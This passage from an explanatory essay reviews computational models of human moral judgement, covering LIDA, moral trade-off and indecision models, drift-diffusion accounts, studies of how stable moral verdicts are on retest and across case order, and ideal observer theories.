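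A mind might use different rules on different occasions, but then something would have to choose between them. *The challenge of moral hierarchy in resource-rational contractualism* cites the persistent influence of model-free decisions as evidence that computing capacity alone does not determine that choice.

### Motives instead of emotion and reason

Greene's theory distinguishes systems mainly by how they work, whereas Bretz and Sun (2018), in *Two Models of Moral Judgment*, start from people's motives. They compared a motivational theory of moral judgement with an existing theory of conflict between emotion and reason, using a computational model of each.

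Ron Sun had previously developed CLARION, a general computer model of the mind in which a person has many basic drives, from hunger and avoiding danger to fairness, belonging and caring for others. Several drives can be active at once. Their strength depends on the person and the situation, and they compete to set the person's goals. Such an account could explain hesitation over the footbridge case as a conflict between wanting to protect the five workers, not wanting to hurt the man, and fearing what other people would think. Emotion and reasoning might then both serve each of these motives, instead of being on opposite sides.

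The simulations in *Two Models of Moral Judgment* reproduced the data that researchers had originally used to support the theory of emotion–reason conflict, along with a wider range of findings. Bretz and Sun conclude that the motivational theory is more accurate. Reproducing the original data shows that they can be explained without a contest between emotion and reason. The wider fit is a better reason to prefer the motivational theory, though a theory with many motives also has more ways to match whatever people do. The evidence would be more convincing if researchers measured the strength of a person's motives beforehand and used it to predict that person's verdicts.

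### Competing for attention

The rules above give a result but not the steps by which a mind might reach it. Wallach, Franklin and Allen describe such steps in detail in *A Conceptual and Computational Model of Moral Decision Making*. Their model, LIDA, is based on global workspace theory, which Bernard Baars proposed in 1988. According to this theory, the mind consists of many specialised processes working in parallel. Some form coalitions, each containing information about part of the current situation, and the coalitions compete for attention. The winner enters the global workspace, which broadcasts its contents to all the other processes. These contents are what the person is conscious of at that moment, and they help recruit processes that can select an action.

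In LIDA, one cycle of sensing, attending and acting takes about 300 milliseconds, but cycles overlap, so five to ten can occur each second. Feelings strengthen the coalitions that include them, so a frightening image of the man falling from the footbridge would be more likely to reach the workspace than the bare fact that five is more than one.

Deliberate decisions take many cycles. Wallach and colleagues adapt an idea from the psychologist William James, who described decisions in terms of proposers, objectors and supporters. In the footbridge case, a proposer might bring the idea of pushing the man to mind, which starts a timer. If the timer runs out before anything else happens, pushing becomes a leading candidate for action. But an objector might bring the man's death to mind, which stops and resets the timer. A supporter might then bring the five workers to mind, which starts the timer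 again.

This could go on forever, so LIDA weakens each proposer, objector or supporter every time it reaches consciousness, and makes each new countdown slightly shorter than the last. Wallach and colleagues also planned a supervising process that would eventually step in and choose, but they had not implemented it.

In LIDA, an objection can block a proposal only temporarily, because it loses force with repetition. Someone might therefore end up favouring the push because the objections had weakened, not because anything had outweighed them. Some responses bypass the competition altogether. An alarm can trigger an action in under 50 milliseconds, as when a driver brakes while only just becoming aware of a car cutting in.

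LIDA's proposers and objectors are simpler than the subsystems in the other models. An objector that brings one man's death to mind is more like a single reason than a method for evaluating acts. LIDA is also mainly a design, and Wallach and colleagues had implemented only parts of it. It grew out of a program that found new postings for US Navy sailors. Their hypotheses about how LIDA could make moral decisions are not yet evidence about how people make them.

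### Striking a compromise

So far, the doctor has had to give the whole dose to one patient. If the medicine could be divided, splitting it might partly satisfy each system. Trolley cases do not allow this kind of compromise, because the only options are to push the man off the bridge or not to push him.

In *A moral trade-off system produces intuitive judgments that are rational and coherent*, Guzmán, Barbato and colleagues (2022) argue that people have a mental system for making such compromises. One part weighs the conflicting values and assigns a level of rightness to every solution the person can conceive of. A second part works out which solutions are available, and a third picks the most right of those. The person is aware only of the result, as a feeling that this solution is the most right.

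Their war dilemma allows compromises. Country A is certain to defeat country B, but it can end the war sooner by bombing civilians. In one scenario, 6 million soldiers will die if there is no bombing. Each civilian killed saves 1.5 soldiers, so killing 4 million civilians would save nearly all the soldiers. Country A can also kill fewer civilians and save fewer soldiers.

Each of 1,745 American adults judged 21 scenarios like this twice. The scenarios differed in how many soldiers were at risk and how many were saved per civilian killed, and 15 offered intermediate options. In one set of judgements, the civilians had opposed the war and the soldiers were conscripts. In the other, either the civilians had supported the war or the soldiers had volunteered.

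In all, 71% of participants chose at least one compromise. On average, their answers closely fitted this formula, which rounds one of the estimated parameters to 2:

rightness = √(*α* × *c*) + √((1 − *α*) × *s*)

Here *c* is the number of civilians spared and *s* the number of soldiers saved, both in millions, and *α* is the weight on civilians. When neither group was willing, *α* was 0.61. In the scenario above, sparing all 4 million civilians scores 1.56 and saving all 6 million soldiers scores 1.53, but sparing 2 million civilians and saving 3 million soldiers scores 2.19. The compromise scores highest because the square roots make each extra million lives in one group add less than the million before it. Without the square roots, one of the extremes would always be at least as good as any compromise.

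When the soldiers had volunteered, the weight on civilians rose to 0.80, which by the same formula raises the best number of civilians to spare from about 2.0 million to about 2.9 million. When the civilians had supported the war, the weight fell to 0.49, which lowers the best number to about 1.6 million.

A group split between two extremes has an average in the middle, so Guzmán and colleagues also tested whether each person's own answers were consistent, using a standard from economics called the generalised axiom of revealed preference. Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone could save 6 million soldiers and no civilians, but chooses to save 2 million of each. They apparently judge 2 million of each better than 6 million soldiers alone, and so better than 5 million. In another scenario, they could save 2 million civilians and 2.5 million soldiers, but choose to save 5 million soldiers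 alone. Now they apparently judge 5 million soldiers alone better than 2 million of each. If saving more lives in either group is always better, no single ranking of the outcomes fits both choices.

A person could commit up to 152 violations of this kind across the 21 scenarios. Simulated people who answered at random had a median of 61. When neither group was willing, 59% of the participants who chose compromises had no violations, and 92% had seven or fewer. Guzmán and colleagues also simulated people who gave consistent extreme answers but sometimes chose a compromise by accident, and only 39% of these had no violations.

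This is strong evidence against a strict veto on killing civilians, at least for most people in this dilemma. Greene had proposed that the prospect of killing an innocent person sets off an emotional alarm. Cosmides and colleagues contrast this alarm with an emotion that works as a currency, which the mind can trade off against other values. An alarm that only forbids should not allow someone to sacrifice 2 million civilians while sparing another 2 million. About a fifth of the participants gave the same extreme answer in all 42 judgements, and some of them may have had such an alarm.

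But Greene can reasonably reply that nobody in the war dilemma uses personal force, so bombing a distant city may not trigger the alarm. In that case, the experiment does not show what happens when the alarm is triggered.

Guzmán and colleagues also go too far in claiming that no inflexible rule could produce consistent compromises. Apart from rounding, someone who always spared half the civilians and saved half the soldiers would pass their test without weighing anything or remembering earlier answers. That rule does not explain the results, because participants saved a larger share of the soldiers when each civilian death saved more of them. But consistency alone does not show that a person is weighing values, or how many systems contribute to the judgement.

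### Conflict and indifference

All these rules eventually produce an answer, but people sometimes don't have one. Flanigan and Si (2026) model this in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*. They study how designers of automated decision rules, such as rules for allocating donated kidneys, can learn what people want by asking them to choose between pairs of options.

In their model, a person has several priorities with different weights. The model adds up the support for each of the two options separately. If *s*⁺ is the total for the first option and *s*⁻ the total for the second, then:

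- the strength of the considerations is *r* = *s*⁺ + *s*⁻
- the balance between them is *κ* = *s*⁺ − *s*⁻

The person is indifferent if *r* is below some threshold. If *r* reaches the threshold, they are in latent conflict when *κ* is small compared with *r*, and otherwise they have a preference. The first two choices in this table come from Flanigan and Si, but the numbers are invented. The threshold for *r* is 0.25, and a preference requires *κ* to be at least a quarter of *r*, whichever option it favours:

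| Choice | *s*⁺ | *s*⁻ | *r* | *κ* | State |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spare a plastic bag or an old sandwich | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.01 | Indifference |
| Spare one's mother or 1,000 strangers | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.85 | 0.05 | Conflict |
| Spare five strangers or one | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.35 | Preference |

A model that keeps only *κ* would treat the first two choices as similar near ties. If an experimenter insists on an answer, the person might answer arbitrarily in both cases, and the trivial choice would look the same as the terrible one in the data.

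There is some evidence that people experience this kind of indecision. Flanigan and Si analysed interviews in which 20 people talked through three choices between kidney patients. Eighteen showed at least one sign of indecision, such as going back and forth or describing the choice as difficult. The experiments in *Indecision Modeling* (2020) let people explicitly report that they were undecided about such choices, and they often did.

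Flanigan and Si then simulated what happens when people must choose anyway. When undecided, some simulated people flipped a coin, others followed their most important priority that favoured either option, and others chose the patient most like themselves. A learning program that took all the answers at face value misjudged the weights by 14% to 24% of the largest possible error. The learned rule lost only 0.5% to 2.6% of the value at stake in a typical decision, but 17% to 39% in the worst cases.

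Letting the simulated people report indecision made learning much faster. With moderate thresholds, the program estimated the weights more accurately from about 25 questions than from 100 forced choices, even when those choices matched its assumptions exactly. A single "undecided" answer worked almost as well as separate answers for conflict and indifference, so the distinction matters more for understanding a person than for estimating their weights. The simulations assumed that people report indecision accurately, but real people might use the option to avoid thinking.

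Forced choices can fail to reveal a priority even when the person feels no conflict. Suppose someone has two equally useful gifts for two people in need, and cares only that each person gets one. The giver has no reason to favour either person for the first gift, because the right choice depends on who gets the second. Flanigan and Si prove that no number of questions about single gifts can reveal a priority with this structure. They also point out that priorities about the overall pattern can make someone's separate answers form a cycle. A researcher might mistake this cycle for confusion, or for a majority vote among the person's systems, when the person has one clear aim that the questions didn't cover.

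### What remains after a decision

A firm decision does not always end the conflict. In "Ethical Consistency" (1965), the philosopher Bernard Williams argued that moral conflicts are in some ways more like conflicts between desires than conflicts between beliefs. A person who decides that a belief is false stops believing it, but a person who has to choose between two things they want may go on wanting the one they gave up. Williams thought that a moral claim can also persist after someone decides against it. In Greek legend, Agamemnon sacrifices his daughter so that his fleet can sail to war. Even a person who was sure that such an act was for the best could reasonably feel terrible about it.

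Philosophers call what is left over moral residue. If the doctor gives the medicine to Alice, she may feel that she owes Bill an apology, although she would make the same choice again. The totals of 18 and 16 do not explain this feeling, since they show only that Alice was the better choice. The separate scores explain it better, because fairness still counts heavily against choosing Alice after the decision. Residue is therefore different from indecision, since in Flanigan and Si's terms *s*⁺ can be large enough for a clear preference while *s*⁻ remains large enough to trouble the person afterwards.

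One participant in the kidney interviews had to choose between a patient with a dependent, who would live another 10 years, and a patient without dependents, who would live another 20. The participant said, "I wouldn't sleep well after making this decision." They were predicting how they would feel after an imaginary choice, so the remark is only weak evidence that the conflict would have lasted.

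Even lasting guilt would not prove that the person had left a duty unfulfilled. A utilitarian can argue that people who feel bad about harming others usually behave better, so it is good that they feel this way even in the rare cases when the harm was right. On this view, the doctor's guilt reflects her character and upbringing, and Bill has no remaining claim on her. Williams's point still holds as a description of how moral conflict feels, but models of the mind cannot establish whether the feeling is correct.

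### Can a model with many parts fit anything?

In the medicine example, putting all the weight on care selects Alice, putting it all on fairness selects Bill, and putting it all on loyalty selects Carl. A psychologist who can choose the weights after seeing the verdict can therefore explain any verdict. Having more systems makes this easier, and so does the freedom to switch between adding, vetoing and bargaining from case to case.

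The number of parts matters less than what a model rules out. Adding scores with fixed weights rules out cycles, however many systems there are. A strict veto on killing civilians rules out compromises that kill some of them, so the war dilemma could count against it. LIDA rules out much less, because its designers can adjust the timers, the strength of each objection and how quickly objections wear out.

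Research on the CNI model shows how quickly a model's flexibility can grow. The model separates sensitivity to consequences, sensitivity to norms and a preference for inaction. Skovgaard-Olsen and Klauer (2026), in *Norm conflicts and morality*, discuss an extension that lets people skip a dilemma when they are uncertain. In its simplest form, the extended model has four parameters. In earlier work, they had found that a version with eight parameters balanced accuracy and simplicity better, because people's sensitivity to consequences and norms differed between kinds of dilemma. But four kinds of dilemma with three possible answers each give only eight independent proportions to explain, so a model with eight parameters is unlikely to fail on those proportions alone.

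The extended model also allows skipping only when neither consequences nor norms determine the answer, so it cannot represent people who skip because the two strongly favour opposite answers. Skovgaard-Olsen and Klauer have proposed a Conflict model that can. Besides checking how well the model fitted, they ran a preregistered experiment to test whether its conflict parameter measures conflict. A further study supported letting people opt out of dilemmas when they feel conflicted.

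Small models can have a similar problem if their conclusions depend on arbitrary choices, as Ann's estimates did in the process dissociation example. In 2020 Baron and Goodwin rejected the CNI model partly because they thought its findings were not robust to changes in how researchers specify it. Gawronski, Conway and colleagues defended the model in reply in *On the validity of the CNI model of moral decision-making* (2020).

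Researchers can reduce these worries about a theory with many systems by estimating its weights from one set of cases and using them to predict verdicts on another. For example, they could ask the doctor about pairs of patients who differ only in need and closeness, and then about pairs who differ only in need and place in the queue. If her answers fixed the weights of care, fairness and loyalty, they would also fix the theory's prediction about Alice, Bill and Carl before she decided, and that prediction could be wrong.

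## Why can the same person judge the same case differently?

The doctor might give the medicine to Alice on Monday and to Bill if the same case came up on Friday, even if she had learned nothing in between and had not changed her mind about what matters. A theory that had her weights exactly right might therefore still fail to predict her choice. Crockett's voting rule allows for this because it gives only the probability of each answer, but it does not describe what happens between reading a case and answering. Models of evidence accumulation describe that process and also predict how long an answer will take.

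### Accumulating evidence

The best-known model of this kind is the drift-diffusion model, which psychologists have mostly used for quick choices between two options. It keeps a running total of the support for one answer over the other. In the footbridge case, suppose a positive total favours pushing the man and a negative total favours not pushing him. The total starts at 0 and changes at each moment by a fixed amount plus a random amount. The fixed amount depends on how strongly the considerations favour one side on balance. The person approves of the push if the total reaches *a* and rejects it if the total reaches −*a*.

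The model has three main parameters:

- the drift *v* is the average change in the total per unit of time
- the noise *s* is the typical size of the random changes over one unit of time
- the threshold *a* is how much support the person needs before answering

Suppose all three are 1, and divide a unit of time into 100 steps. Each step adds 0.01 from the drift and a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.1. In a single step the noise is about ten times as large as the drift, so the total jerks up and down. Over 100 steps, however, the drift adds 1, while the random amounts partly cancel out, so their sum has a standard deviation of only 1. The total therefore usually reaches the upper threshold first, but a run of negative random amounts can take it to the lower one.

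When the total starts midway between the thresholds, the probability of reaching the upper one first is:

*P* = 1 ÷ [1 + exp(−2*va*/*s*²)]

With *a* and *s* at 1, a drift of 1 gives a probability of 0.88, and a drift of 0.1 gives 0.55. If the person judges the case twice and the two runs are independent, the probability that the answers agree is *P*² + (1 − *P*)². This is 79% for the larger drift and 50.5% for the smaller one. With the smaller drift, knowing someone's first answer barely helps us predict their next one, even though the considerations slightly favour pushing every time.

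The formula is the same as Crockett's softmax rule, with 2*va*/*s*² in place of *βV*. Accumulation is therefore one way a mind could produce softmax probabilities. On this account, *β* is higher when people are more cautious or their evidence is less noisy, and their choices then follow the values more closely.

Caution helps much less in close cases. Doubling the threshold raises the probability from 0.88 to 0.98 when the drift is 1, but only from 0.55 to 0.60 when it is 0.1. To reach 0.88 with a drift of 0.1, the person would need ten times the original threshold, and the average decision would take a hundred times as long as it did with a drift of 1. A new argument might help more than spending longer collecting the same kind of noisy evidence, because it could change the drift.

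*Emotion-Driven Moral Evaluation* (Lin, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) explains two parameters that fuller versions of the model add. The first is the starting point, which can lie nearer to one threshold and represents a bias the person has before considering the case. The second is non-decision time, which covers taking in the question and pressing a key. Lin and colleagues asked 30 students to classify words such as "loyalty" and "betrayal" as moral or immoral. More emotional words seemed to speed up the accumulation of evidence for "moral" answers and to lower the threshold for "immoral" answers, though the second result was less certain. Emotion could therefore make a judgement faster either by strengthening the evidence or by reducing how much of it people need. However, classifying single words is very different from judging a dilemma.

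### Comparing wrongs and comparing sizes

*Moral and perceptual conflict processing are implemented by distinct brain activation* (Zhu, Grueschow and colleagues, 2026) tested whether one accumulation model could describe both moral and non-moral choices. Participants first rated pictures by the severity of the moral violation each one showed. They then saw the pictures in pairs while in a brain scanner. For some pairs they chose the worse violation, and for others the picture that covered more of the background. The researchers had edited and selected the pictures so that severity and size were unrelated.

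One of four tested versions of the drift-diffusion model fitted both kinds of choice best. In this version, the threshold stays constant during a decision, and the drift is weaker when the two pictures are closer in severity or size. People who needed a lot of evidence to choose the worse violation also tended to need a lot to choose the larger picture (their two thresholds correlated at 0.54). The speed of accumulation also correlated between the two kinds of choice, at 0.45, as did non-decision time, at 0.68.

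Brain activity differed between the moral and size tasks. No region responded significantly to the closeness of the choice in both tasks, and activity in the right temporoparietal junction rose for closer moral choices but fell for closer choices about size. In Marr's terms, the two kinds of choice seem to share an algorithm but not a physical mechanism.

Zhu and colleagues say two wrongs are in "conflict" when their ratings are close, but they measured only the gap between the ratings on a single scale. A small gap could therefore reflect either latent conflict over two atrocities or indifference between two trivial wrongs. The study gives good reason to think that people accumulate noisy evidence when they compare wrongs, but it does not show whether that evidence comes from separate systems.

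### When the learning systems disagree

In *Conflict and competition between model-based and model-free control*, Lei and Solway (2022) combined an accumulation model with the two learning systems. They analysed four datasets from 553 people who had done versions of the two-step task. The task was not moral, because participants were only trying to win points.

Most earlier work, like Crockett's rule, assumed that the mind simply adds the two systems' values. Lei and Solway let the influence of each system, and the height of the threshold, change with the amount of disagreement. Their measure of disagreement was:

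value conflict = |(model-based advantage of option 1) − (model-free advantage of option 1)|

In the invented numbers used earlier for Crockett's rule, pushing the man has a model-based advantage of +4 and a model-free advantage of −3, so the value conflict is |4 − (−3)| = 7. Opening the trapdoor has the same model-based advantage but a model-free advantage of −1, so the value conflict is 5.

Lei and Solway found that people relied less on the model-based system, which plans, as value conflict rose. This happened in all four data sets when the two systems favoured the same option, and in three of the four when they favoured different ones. In three data sets, people also became more cautious, setting higher thresholds. Lei and Solway had expected people to rely more on the model-based system when the two systems favoured different options and disagreed strongly, much as people concentrate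 harder when a habit gets in the way of a task.

If moral judgement works the same way, a strong aversion to pushing would count against the sacrifice both directly and by weakening the case for it. Suppose the disagreement cut the model-based value of pushing from 4 to 3. The total would fall from −0.5 to −1.5, and the probability of favouring the push from 0.38 to 0.18. But nobody has shown this for moral dilemmas, and the explanation is uncertain even in experiments where people choose for points. In three of the data sets, disagreement between the systems correlated at more than 0.9 with how strongly the model-free system preferred one option, so the strength of that preference alone might have caused the effect.

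### Asking the same question again

The most direct way to measure stability is to ask people about the same case more than once. In *Once a Utilitarian, Consistently a Utilitarian?*, Helzer and colleagues (2017) gave 122 adults a set of sacrificial dilemmas in two sessions at least eight days apart. People's average answers in the two sessions correlated at 0.66, which the researchers considered highly consistent. But someone who accepted one sacrifice and rejected another in the first session could reverse both answers in the second and still have the same average.

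In *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022) asked 288 people to rate six sacrifices on a seven-point scale and to rate them again about a week later. On average, 14% of answers to a dilemma switched between "should" and "should not". The figure was 8% for the transplant case, 10% for the footbridge case and 20% for a case about diverting poisonous gas from five workers towards one. The average reversal covered about 3.6 points of the scale, so most were more than small shifts around the midpoint. However, 46% of participants reversed none of their six answers.

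People might reverse a judgement because they have found a good reason to. To check this, the researchers asked everyone back for a third session, and 241 people gave usable answers. If each answer to a dilemma is an independent run of the same noisy process, half of the people who reversed between the first two sessions should reverse again in the third, because their third answer is as likely to match the first as the second. If they had changed their minds for lasting reasons, few should reverse again. The odds of a reversal were about five times higher for people who had already reversed their answer to that dilemma than for people who had not. People who said that thinking about a dilemma or discussing it had changed their mind accounted for only about a fifth of the reversals. Such self-reports are not very reliable, but both results suggest that most of the reversals were not considered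 changes of view.

In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) repeated the same questions many more times. Participants chose which of two patients should get a kidney, in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six of the choices came up in every session, mixed in with others, and the researchers shuffled the layout to make them harder to recognise. In the larger of two studies, with 52 people in the analysis, each of the six appeared twice per session.

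Three of the choices were easy. In one, both patients would gain ten years of life, but the first had waited seven years and the second only one, and the first was also healthier and would be able to work more. The other three choices were controversial. In one of these, the first patient would gain ten years, had waited five years and had an elderly dependent. The second would gain twenty years and be able to work twice as many hours, but had waited three years, had no dependents and was obese.

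People gave their own usual answer about 99% of the time on the easy choices and 86% to 88% of the time on the controversial ones. Nobody can score below 50% on this measure, and a person who tossed a coin 20 times would score about 59% on average, so even the controversial answers were far from random. In the accumulation model with *a* and *s* set to 1, these figures imply a drift of about 2.3 for the easy choices and a little under 1 for the controversial ones. If someone gives their usual answer 87% of the time, two of their answers to the same case will agree about 77% of the time.

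Only 5 of the 52 people gave the same answer every time on all six choices. But people disagreed with each other much more than they disagreed with themselves. In the controversial choice just described, 53% of all answers favoured the first patient, but on average each person gave the same answer 86% of the time. An even split in a survey can therefore come from people with fairly firm and opposite views, rather than from people who can't decide.

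The results fit the accumulation model in an important respect. The researchers used each person's choices to estimate how much weight that person gave each feature of the patients, then calculated a priority score for every patient. In the controversial cases, people's choices were more stable when their scores for the two patients were further apart (a correlation of 0.43), as we should expect if a larger gap produces a stronger drift.

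Unusual answers were also slower. For the choice described above, people took 13.7 seconds on average when they departed from their usual answer and 9.1 seconds when they gave it. The simplest version of the model doesn't predict this for a single person, because if the drift is fixed and the starting point is midway between the two thresholds, both take equally long to reach on average. But people with a weak drift are slow whichever answer they give, and they also give most of the unusual answers, so pooling everyone's answers would make the unusual ones look slower. Another possible explanation is that a person's drift varies from day to day.

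Boerstler and colleagues favour something like this last explanation. They trained a separate statistical model on each session and found that two models of the same person agreed on about 80% of all possible pairs of patients. Models of an imaginary person who always followed a fixed rule, with no noise in their choices, agreed on about 88%. The researchers took the difference as evidence that people change how they decide from one session to the next. But a real person with constant priorities and some noise would also fall short of 88%, so the comparison cannot distinguish changing priorities from noise.

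Careless clicking seems unlikely to explain the instability, because participants had to confirm each choice and went back to change it less than 2% of the time. Some people may have been indifferent between the patients, which would make alternating reasonable. Others may have cared about the overall pattern of decisions in the way Flanigan and Si describe.

These studies deliberately used difficult cases, and people's judgements may be more stable on the moral questions they care about in daily life. Luttrell and Togans (2020) note in *The Stability of Moralized Attitudes Over Time* that people tend to keep an attitude when it is directly challenged if they see it as a moral one.

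### The order of the cases

Unlike retests, experiments can show why an answer changed if they vary one feature of the situation and keep the case the same. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, gave people pairs of cases in different orders. The order affected judgements of the switch case more than those of the footbridge case, and people were more likely to judge the two cases equivalent if they had read the footbridge case first. Professional philosophers showed order effects about as large as other people's.

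The philosophers may have been answering quickly, so Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015), in *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise, and Reflection*, gave philosophers more opportunity to reflect. The study compared 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy to 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. Half of each group had to wait at least 15 seconds before answering and were told to consider arguments on both sides and how they would respond to variants of the case. Most of the philosophers would have recognised a trolley problem and could have guessed what came next.

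The order effects were as large among philosophers as among the other academics, and the delay did not reduce them. They were also no smaller among people who claimed expertise on these problems or said they had held a stable opinion before the study. The philosophers were as sensitive to wording as the other academics. In one problem, a disease threatens 800 people, and a programme is described either as one that will "save" 200 of them or as one that will let 600 "die", which is the same outcome. *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, a guest post on the philosophy website Daily Nous, reports that later studies have confirmed the findings about philosophers.

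The accumulation model could represent the effect of an earlier case as a shift in the starting point. With a drift of 0.1 and thresholds at 1 and −1, starting at 0.5 instead of −0.5 raises the probability of approval from 0.29 to 0.79. With a drift of 1, the same shift raises it from 0.64 to 0.97. The order of the cases would then change which answer is more likely only when the considerations are close to balanced.

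A network of beliefs offers a different explanation. Someone who condemns the push may come to think that it is wrong to kill one person to save five, and then apply that belief to the switch. The 2012 study gives this some support, because the order of the cases affected whether philosophers later endorsed the doctrine of double effect, which holds that killing someone as a means is worse than killing them as a side effect. It is not obvious how a voting model with fixed values would explain that. But the other participants did not show this effect, although the order of the cases did affect whether they endorsed a different principle. People may also simply want their answers to look consistent.

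The order experiments compare groups, and nobody reads the same pair of cases for the first time in both orders. A difference between the groups shows that some people would have answered differently in the other order, but not which people.

### Interrupting a decision

If support for an answer rises and falls while a person thinks, their choice should depend partly on when they have to make it. In *Biasing moral decisions by exploiting the dynamics of eye gaze*, Pärnamets, Johansson and colleagues (2015) used this idea to try to influence people's answers. Participants heard a statement such as "Murder is sometimes justifiable" and saw two possible answers on a screen, while a camera tracked their eyes. In the main experiment, a computer secretly picked one answer at random as the target. It prompted the participant to choose once they had looked at the target for at least 750 milliseconds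 and at the other answer for at least 250. If this had not happened within three seconds, it prompted them anyway.

The 20 participants chose the target 58.2% of the time, although chance would give 50%. In a follow-up with 21 people, who could also answer before the computer asked, the figure was 55.4%. The explanation comes from a version of the accumulation model in which attention matters. While a person looks at one option, the total moves towards it at a rate that depends on:

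*d* × (value of the option in view − *θ* × value of the other option)

Here *d* sets the overall speed, and *θ* is a number between 0 and 1 that discounts the option the person is not looking at. If someone is interrupted just after looking mostly at the target, the total should therefore be on the target's side.

Newell and Le Pelley objected in 2018 that the analysis had left out the trials that ran to three seconds. Suppose a person always chooses the answer they preferred from the start, and looks at it more. In 100 trials, the random target matches their preference about 50 times, and they look at it long enough in all of these. In the other 50, they sometimes barely glance at the target, so perhaps 20 trials reach the three-second limit. If we discard those 20, the person has chosen the target in 50 of the remaining 80 trials, or 62.5%, even though the timing has not influenced them.

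Newell and Le Pelley found no effect on moral answers in their own experiment once they counted every trial, whereas Pärnamets and colleagues had reported that their effect remained when they did the same. Falandays and Spivey (2020), in *Biasing Moral Decisions Using Eye Movements*, tried to resolve the disagreement with 56 students and a new set of moral statements, chosen because a similar group had divided almost evenly over them. The students chose the target 62.7% of the time when timed-out trials were excluded and 52.3% when they were included. The smaller figure was statistically significant in a simple test, but not in one that allowed for differences between people and between statements. The timing of a question may have a small influence when people are nearly undecided, but most of the original effect probably came from excluding the timed-out trials.

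### Four sources of unpredictability

An outside observer could fail to predict a moral judgement for several different reasons, the simplest of which is random noise. A person in exactly the same state, facing exactly the same case, might answer differently because the process contains an element of chance, as in the drift-diffusion model. Even an observer who knew everything about the person could then predict only the probability of each answer. If the person gives their usual answer 87% of the time, the observer's predictions cannot be right more often than that.

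A person may judge the same case differently because the context has changed in ways an observer didn't measure. The person may be tired, have just read a different case, or be sitting next to someone who disapproves of them. These influences may be entirely regular, and an observer who measured them would make better predictions. The order and wording experiments are strong evidence that context matters, because the researchers assigned the order and wording at random.

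The retest results fit noise well, since people reverse their judgements most often in close cases and tend not to stick with the new answer. But they fit unmeasured differences in context nearly as well, because no two sessions are alike. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong list possible influences, such as passing emotions and pressure to conform, but did not measure them. The design of the kidney study suggests a partial test. If moods that last all day cause the reversals, two answers from the same session should agree more often than two from different sessions. If the cause is noise that starts afresh with each decision, both pairs should agree equally often.

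A process can also be unpredictable without any randomness if tiny differences grow. If each step of someone's thinking doubled any difference in the starting state, a difference of one millionth would exceed 1 after 20 steps. Measuring the starting state a thousand times more precisely would let an observer predict only about ten steps further ahead. A near tie is a milder problem, because a small change matters only near the point where the verdict flips. In the network with four elements, changing the weight *x* from 1.99 to 2.01 reverses the verdict, but changing it from 1 to 1.02 does not. The retests suggest near ties, because people answer more consistently as the gap between the options widens. None of these studies tested whether small differences grow during moral thought, so there is no good evidence yet that they do.

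Finally, a process may have no shortcut, meaning that nobody can find its result with much less work than carrying out the process. This property is separate from instability. A person could work through a long chain of moral reasoning and reach the same verdict every time, while an observer who knew all their beliefs had no quicker way to derive it. The observer could still predict the next answer perfectly by looking up the last one, so retests cannot detect this kind of unpredictability. It matters most for a verdict that nobody has reached before.

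## What is an idealised verdict, and whose is it if the mind is divided?

An idealised verdict is the one a doctor would reach with full information and unlimited time to think, conditions under which no doctor has ever judged a case. If the doctor would give the medicine to Alice on some days and to Bill on others, we might still hope that she would settle on one of them if she knew more and thought better. Philosophers who appeal to such verdicts have to say what the improvements are and which features of the doctor stay the same, since improving everything about her might leave us with somebody else's verdict.

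Theorists also disagree about how an idealised verdict relates to rightness. On a constitutive view, an act is right because an idealised person would approve of it. On an evidential view, the idealised person is only better placed to notice that the act is right.

### The ideal observer

In 1952 Roderick Firth proposed that calling an act right means that any ideal observer would react to it in a certain way. The observer knows and can vividly imagine every non-moral fact. The observer also has no personal stake in the case, feels no love or hatred for particular individuals, is consistent, and is otherwise a normal human being. Firth left out moral knowledge because it would be circular to define rightness by the reactions of someone who already knows what is right.

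Firth's view is constitutive, and his ideal observer keeps every trait of a normal mind that he doesn't idealise, including however many moral subsystems it has. An ideal observer could therefore still recoil from pushing the man in the footbridge case, since an aversion to pushing people is not a feeling about any particular man. Firth's definition also requires that any ideal observer would react the same way, so if some would approve of the push and others would condemn it, the push is neither right nor wrong.

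Ben-Moshe, in *A Defense of Modest Ideal Observer Theory*, objects that Firth's observer is so godlike that it is unclear how we could find out what it would feel, or why we should care. He prefers Adam Smith's eighteenth-century idea of an impartial spectator. People learn to see themselves as others see them, notice that real onlookers are often ignorant or biased, and come to imagine an onlooker who is neither. At first this spectator may share their society's blind spots, so slaveholders may imagine someone who is fair only to other slaveholders. A universal spectator considers everyone the act affects. This standard is still constitutive, but people can build it from abilities they already have.

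Both accounts require impartiality, which in a mind like the doctor's favours some systems over others. It would weaken her loyalty to her friend and her brother before her systems compete, while leaving care and fairness almost unchanged.

### Better-informed versions of oneself

Richard Brandt started from a person's own desires in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979). He counted desires as rational if they would survive what he called cognitive psychotherapy, in which the person repeatedly and vividly brings relevant information to mind, without anyone praising or criticising their desires. Rosati (1995) notes that Brandt required only the information available to the person, but she regards full information as a natural extension of his view.

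The treatment resembles retraining a model-free value through imagined experience. If repeatedly picturing the rescued workers made someone's aversion to pushing fade, Brandt would call the aversion irrational. But if the aversion came from a Pavlovian response that imagining could not change, it would survive the treatment and so count as rational, even if it made little sense to the person who had it.

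Brandt counted an act as wrong if it would violate the moral code that fully rational people would support for a society in which they expected to live. The idealised attitude is therefore towards a code rather than individual acts. Brandt stipulated this definition because he was proposing a clearer replacement for the ordinary word "wrong".

In *Moral Realism* (1986), Peter Railton imagines A+, a version of a person A who has complete and vivid knowledge of themselves and their circumstances and is perfectly skilled at choosing means to ends. He asks what A+ would want A to want if A+ were about to find themselves in A's position. In his example, a traveller called Lonnie feels ill and craves a glass of milk. Lonnie-Plus knows that Lonnie is dehydrated and that milk would make him worse, so he would want Lonnie to want clear fluids, even though Lonnie would find them unpleasant. The idealisation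 changes only the adviser, leaving Lonnie's body, tastes and situation as they are.

Railton holds that facts about Lonnie's body and circumstances make clear fluids good for him, and that these facts also explain why a well-informed adviser would recommend them. He denies that the adviser's wishes make the fluids good for Lonnie, as a constitutive view would claim.

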